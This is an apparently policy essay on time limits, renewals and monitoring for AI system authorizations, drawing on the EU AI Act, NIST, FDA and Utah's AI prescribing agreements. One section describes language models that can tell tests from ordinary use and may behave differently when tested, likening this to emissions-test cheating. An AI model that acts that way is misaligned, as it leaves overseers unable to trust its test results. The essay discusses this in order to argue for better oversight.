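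Under the EU's AI Act, some high-risk systems need a certificate from a notified body, a government-approved organization that assesses products. The European Commission's *Article 44* sets a maximum of five years for systems under Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices and machinery, and four years for those under Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as biometrics and hiring. A provider can apply for an extension, which requires a reassessment. The notified body can suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider doesn't fix the problem, though the provider can appeal.

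No certificate is likely to expire soon. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The unofficial guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the delay as 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I. Under the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, the time limit also won't apply to most Annex III systems other than biometric ones, because their providers assess their own products and receive no certificate. The main safeguard for these systems is an event trigger, the requirement for a new assessment after a substantial modification.

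Four years is a long time for an AI certificate to remain valid. If AI time horizons kept doubling about every four months, as they have recently, they would double about 12 times before the certificate expired. That pace may not last, but a test of a system's resistance to attack in the first year would still be weak evidence of its resistance in the fourth.

American federal agencies are moving away from fixed time limits. A senior official must formally accept the risk of running an information system, including any AI in it, and agencies traditionally had to repeat this authorization at least every three years. Guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology now lets agencies with good monitoring use ongoing authorization, which has no fixed end date. The official still reviews the system at set intervals and after events such as a major change or a new threat, but the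 authorization no longer lapses if a review is late. This avoids needless shutdowns. However, whoever wants the system stopped must again prove that it should be. The process also deals mainly with security and privacy, so a system could pass while giving worse advice than before.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, doesn't put an end date on its clearances. Since a 2022 change in the law, a manufacturer can ask the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan describes future changes to the software, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they bring. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. This is a good way to handle frequent updates, but it covers only what the manufacturer does, and a hospital's patients can change even when everyone follows the plan.

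*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) proposes something similar. It describes five levels based on the user's role, from an operator who directs the agent to an observer who can only watch it or shut it off. A developer would submit an agent to an outside body with evidence that it stays within a certain level. After private tests, that body would issue an autonomy certificate for a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and environment.

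A change to any of these can invalidate the certificate. The proposal's examples include a new tool that lets the agent alter a database and a move from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. The developer would then go through certification again, although the process could be faster for a minor update. The proposal sets no fixed term for renewal, so if the environment changes gradually, or an attacker changes it, the certificate may no longer fit without anyone realizing. A long time limit would help catch such cases.

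The levels could also make a lapse less drastic. An agent whose certificate has expired could drop to a level at which a person approves its important actions, much as a pilot without recent landings may still fly alone.

### Utah's one-year agreements

Utah combines a time limit with monthly performance reports. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title, lasts 12 months from signature. During that time, the state refrains from enforcing certain licensing rules against Doctronic. The AI may renew prescriptions only for listed drugs, and the company must report every month how often physicians agreed with the AI's approvals and refusals.

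Either the office or the company can also end the agreement early, at any time and for any reason. The agreement becomes void if Doctronic fails to meet its obligations and can't offer an adequate plan to fix the problem. If a relevant law changes and the parties can't agree on new terms, the agreement ends the day the new law takes effect. The main terms don't list a new AI model as a reason to repeat the first 250 checks, although Doctronic must follow its approved proposal and needs written approval to amend it. For a system whose record covers only one version, it would be safer to explicitly require new checks when the model changes.

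To continue, Doctronic had to request an extension at least 30 days before the end. The agreement allowed only one, but the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in force since May, allows up to two 12-month extensions. The law also requires the office to audit participants regularly and to decide on each request before the current period ends.

*Utah Admin. Code R166-72-7* (2024) lists what the office may consider when deciding whether to extend an agreement: whether the company's participation has been useful to the state's program, whether an extension would teach the state more, whether new AI laws are coming, and anything else relevant. The office can consider safety only under the last factor. The audits and monthly reports cover safety, but its absence from the list suggests that the 12-month limit is mainly meant to help the state learn how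 to regulate AI. The office says it makes these agreements to gather evidence on whether a rule needs updating. The time limit gives Utah a regular chance to set new conditions, and after three years the state has to change the rule or end the experiment.

The limit shifts the burden of proof less than it does for American pilots, because Utah's office needs no reason to end an agreement, while the FAA needs evidence to revoke a pilot's certificate. The expiry date does require the office to make a decision it could otherwise put off.

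A time limit also doesn't replace the power to stop a system early. Doctronic's AI began operating in January 2026. On April 20, six months before the agreement was due to end, the state's medical licensing board sent a letter strongly recommending that the project be suspended, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's reply the next day, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

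The evidence at that point was thin. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months after the launch, mentions no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses. A licensed practitioner still had to authorize every renewal, so letting the project continue seems defensible. The same evidence would have been a poor basis for letting the AI renew prescriptions alone. Collecting it also took about half of the 12 months, partly because that period had started more than two months before the first renewal.

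Utah has since extended AI prescribing from renewals to first prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a project in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne creams. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500 patients, the AI prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample. The project ends on October 5, 2027.

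Utah sensibly lets the AI do more once enough cases have been checked, and sets a date when everyone has to reconsider the arrangement. But the state can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor interviewed by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission, and no agreement with Utah can settle that question.

### Tests that models recognize

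Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. Testing those cars every month instead of every year would just have produced more passing results. AI models raise a similar concern, because researchers have found that language models can often tell a test from ordinary use. This matters even if a model doesn't intend to deceive anyone, since it may have learned to be more careful with the kind of question that appears in tests.

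A shorter time limit doesn't help with faults that the test can't detect. It is better to judge the system on real work and choose the cases afterwards, as Utah's reviewers do when they sample renewals at random, so that the system can't single out the cases someone will check. Results from the first stage are weaker evidence in this respect, because a physician sees every case and the system's instructions might reveal that. Reviewers should compare error rates before and after the AI starts to act alone.

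Sampling real work can't cover rare emergencies or attacks that nobody has tried yet, so artificial tests are still needed. But a renewal based only on such tests deserves less trust than one that also uses ordinary cases.

### Renewals that become routine

A check can become a formality if people repeat it often enough, as the FAA feared with flight reviews. An office that had to renew dozens of AI systems every 12 days would probably soon approve them without reading much.

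One way to notice this is to count refusals. If about 5 percent of systems should fail, the chance that 60 renewals in a row turn up no failure is less than 5 percent. After such a run, the office should suspect the test before concluding that the systems are sound. It could submit a system with a known fault and see whether the reviewers find it. Utah's cap on extensions also helps, because no agreement can run past its third year, even if approval has become routine.

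### When authority lapses suddenly

When a surgeon's authority lapses, colleagues can take over, but when an AI system's authority lapses, every copy stops on the same day. Doctronic's proposal describes rural areas with few doctors and some Utah counties with no primary care providers. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, so a patient who relied on it might have only a few weeks to find a doctor.

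The delay may not be the provider's fault. In 2023 the EU extended many older medical device certificates because the notified bodies could not reassess all the devices in time, which might have left hospitals short of them. A deadline that regulators have to postpone for everyone doesn't protect patients from the few unsafe devices.

This is a better argument for ending the system's authority gradually than for having no time limit. The regulator could start its review months before the authority expires and let the system continue for a short time if the regulator is late. After that, a doctor could approve each prescription renewal, as in the first stage of Utah's projects, so that patients still get their drugs. An immediate stop makes sense only when there is evidence of danger, and then the regulator should revoke the system's authority anyway.

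An AI system's authority can expire with less disruption only if enough doctors are available and still good at the task. That becomes less certain the longer the system has worked well.

### The people who supervise the system

The doctors, pilots and engineers who supervise AI systems lose skills they don't use, so skill decay remains a reason for a time limit on their authority. Evidence from cockpits and colonoscopy clinics suggests that working with automation every day doesn't replace practice without it. A physician who has approved 2,000 of an AI's renewals has practised agreeing with the AI, which is different from reading a patient's record and deciding alone.

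Errors may also be too rare to keep reviewers alert. If one renewal in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who checks 200 a month will see one about every five months. Dinsmore reports that Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, which doesn't pay for much of a physician's time. Feng and colleagues ask how to keep users from rubber-stamping an agent's actions, but leave the question open.

Weak supervision can even make an AI system look better. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its system's recommendations, but that figure depends on the clinicians as well as the system. If an AI is wrong in 4 percent of cases, reviewers who catch nine in ten of its errors will agree with it 96.4 percent of the time. If their attention slips and they catch only three in ten, agreement rises to 98.8 percent. Anyone using the agreement rate to decide whether to renew the AI's authority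 would then be more inclined to renew it.

Airports partly address the same problem with software that sometimes shows security officers an X-ray image containing a fake weapon, to see whether they notice. A hospital could add a few wrong recommendations to the reviewers' queue and stop any that the reviewers miss before they reach a pharmacy. That would give reviewers practice at finding errors and measure how many they miss.

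A recency rule could require reviewers to complete a minimum number of these test cases, and to make some decisions without the AI's advice, within a set period. No study yet shows what the number or the period should be. The rule should affect the AI's authority as well as the reviewer's. If too few reviewers meet the requirement, the hospital should stop the system from acting alone until enough of them do, even if the system hasn't changed.
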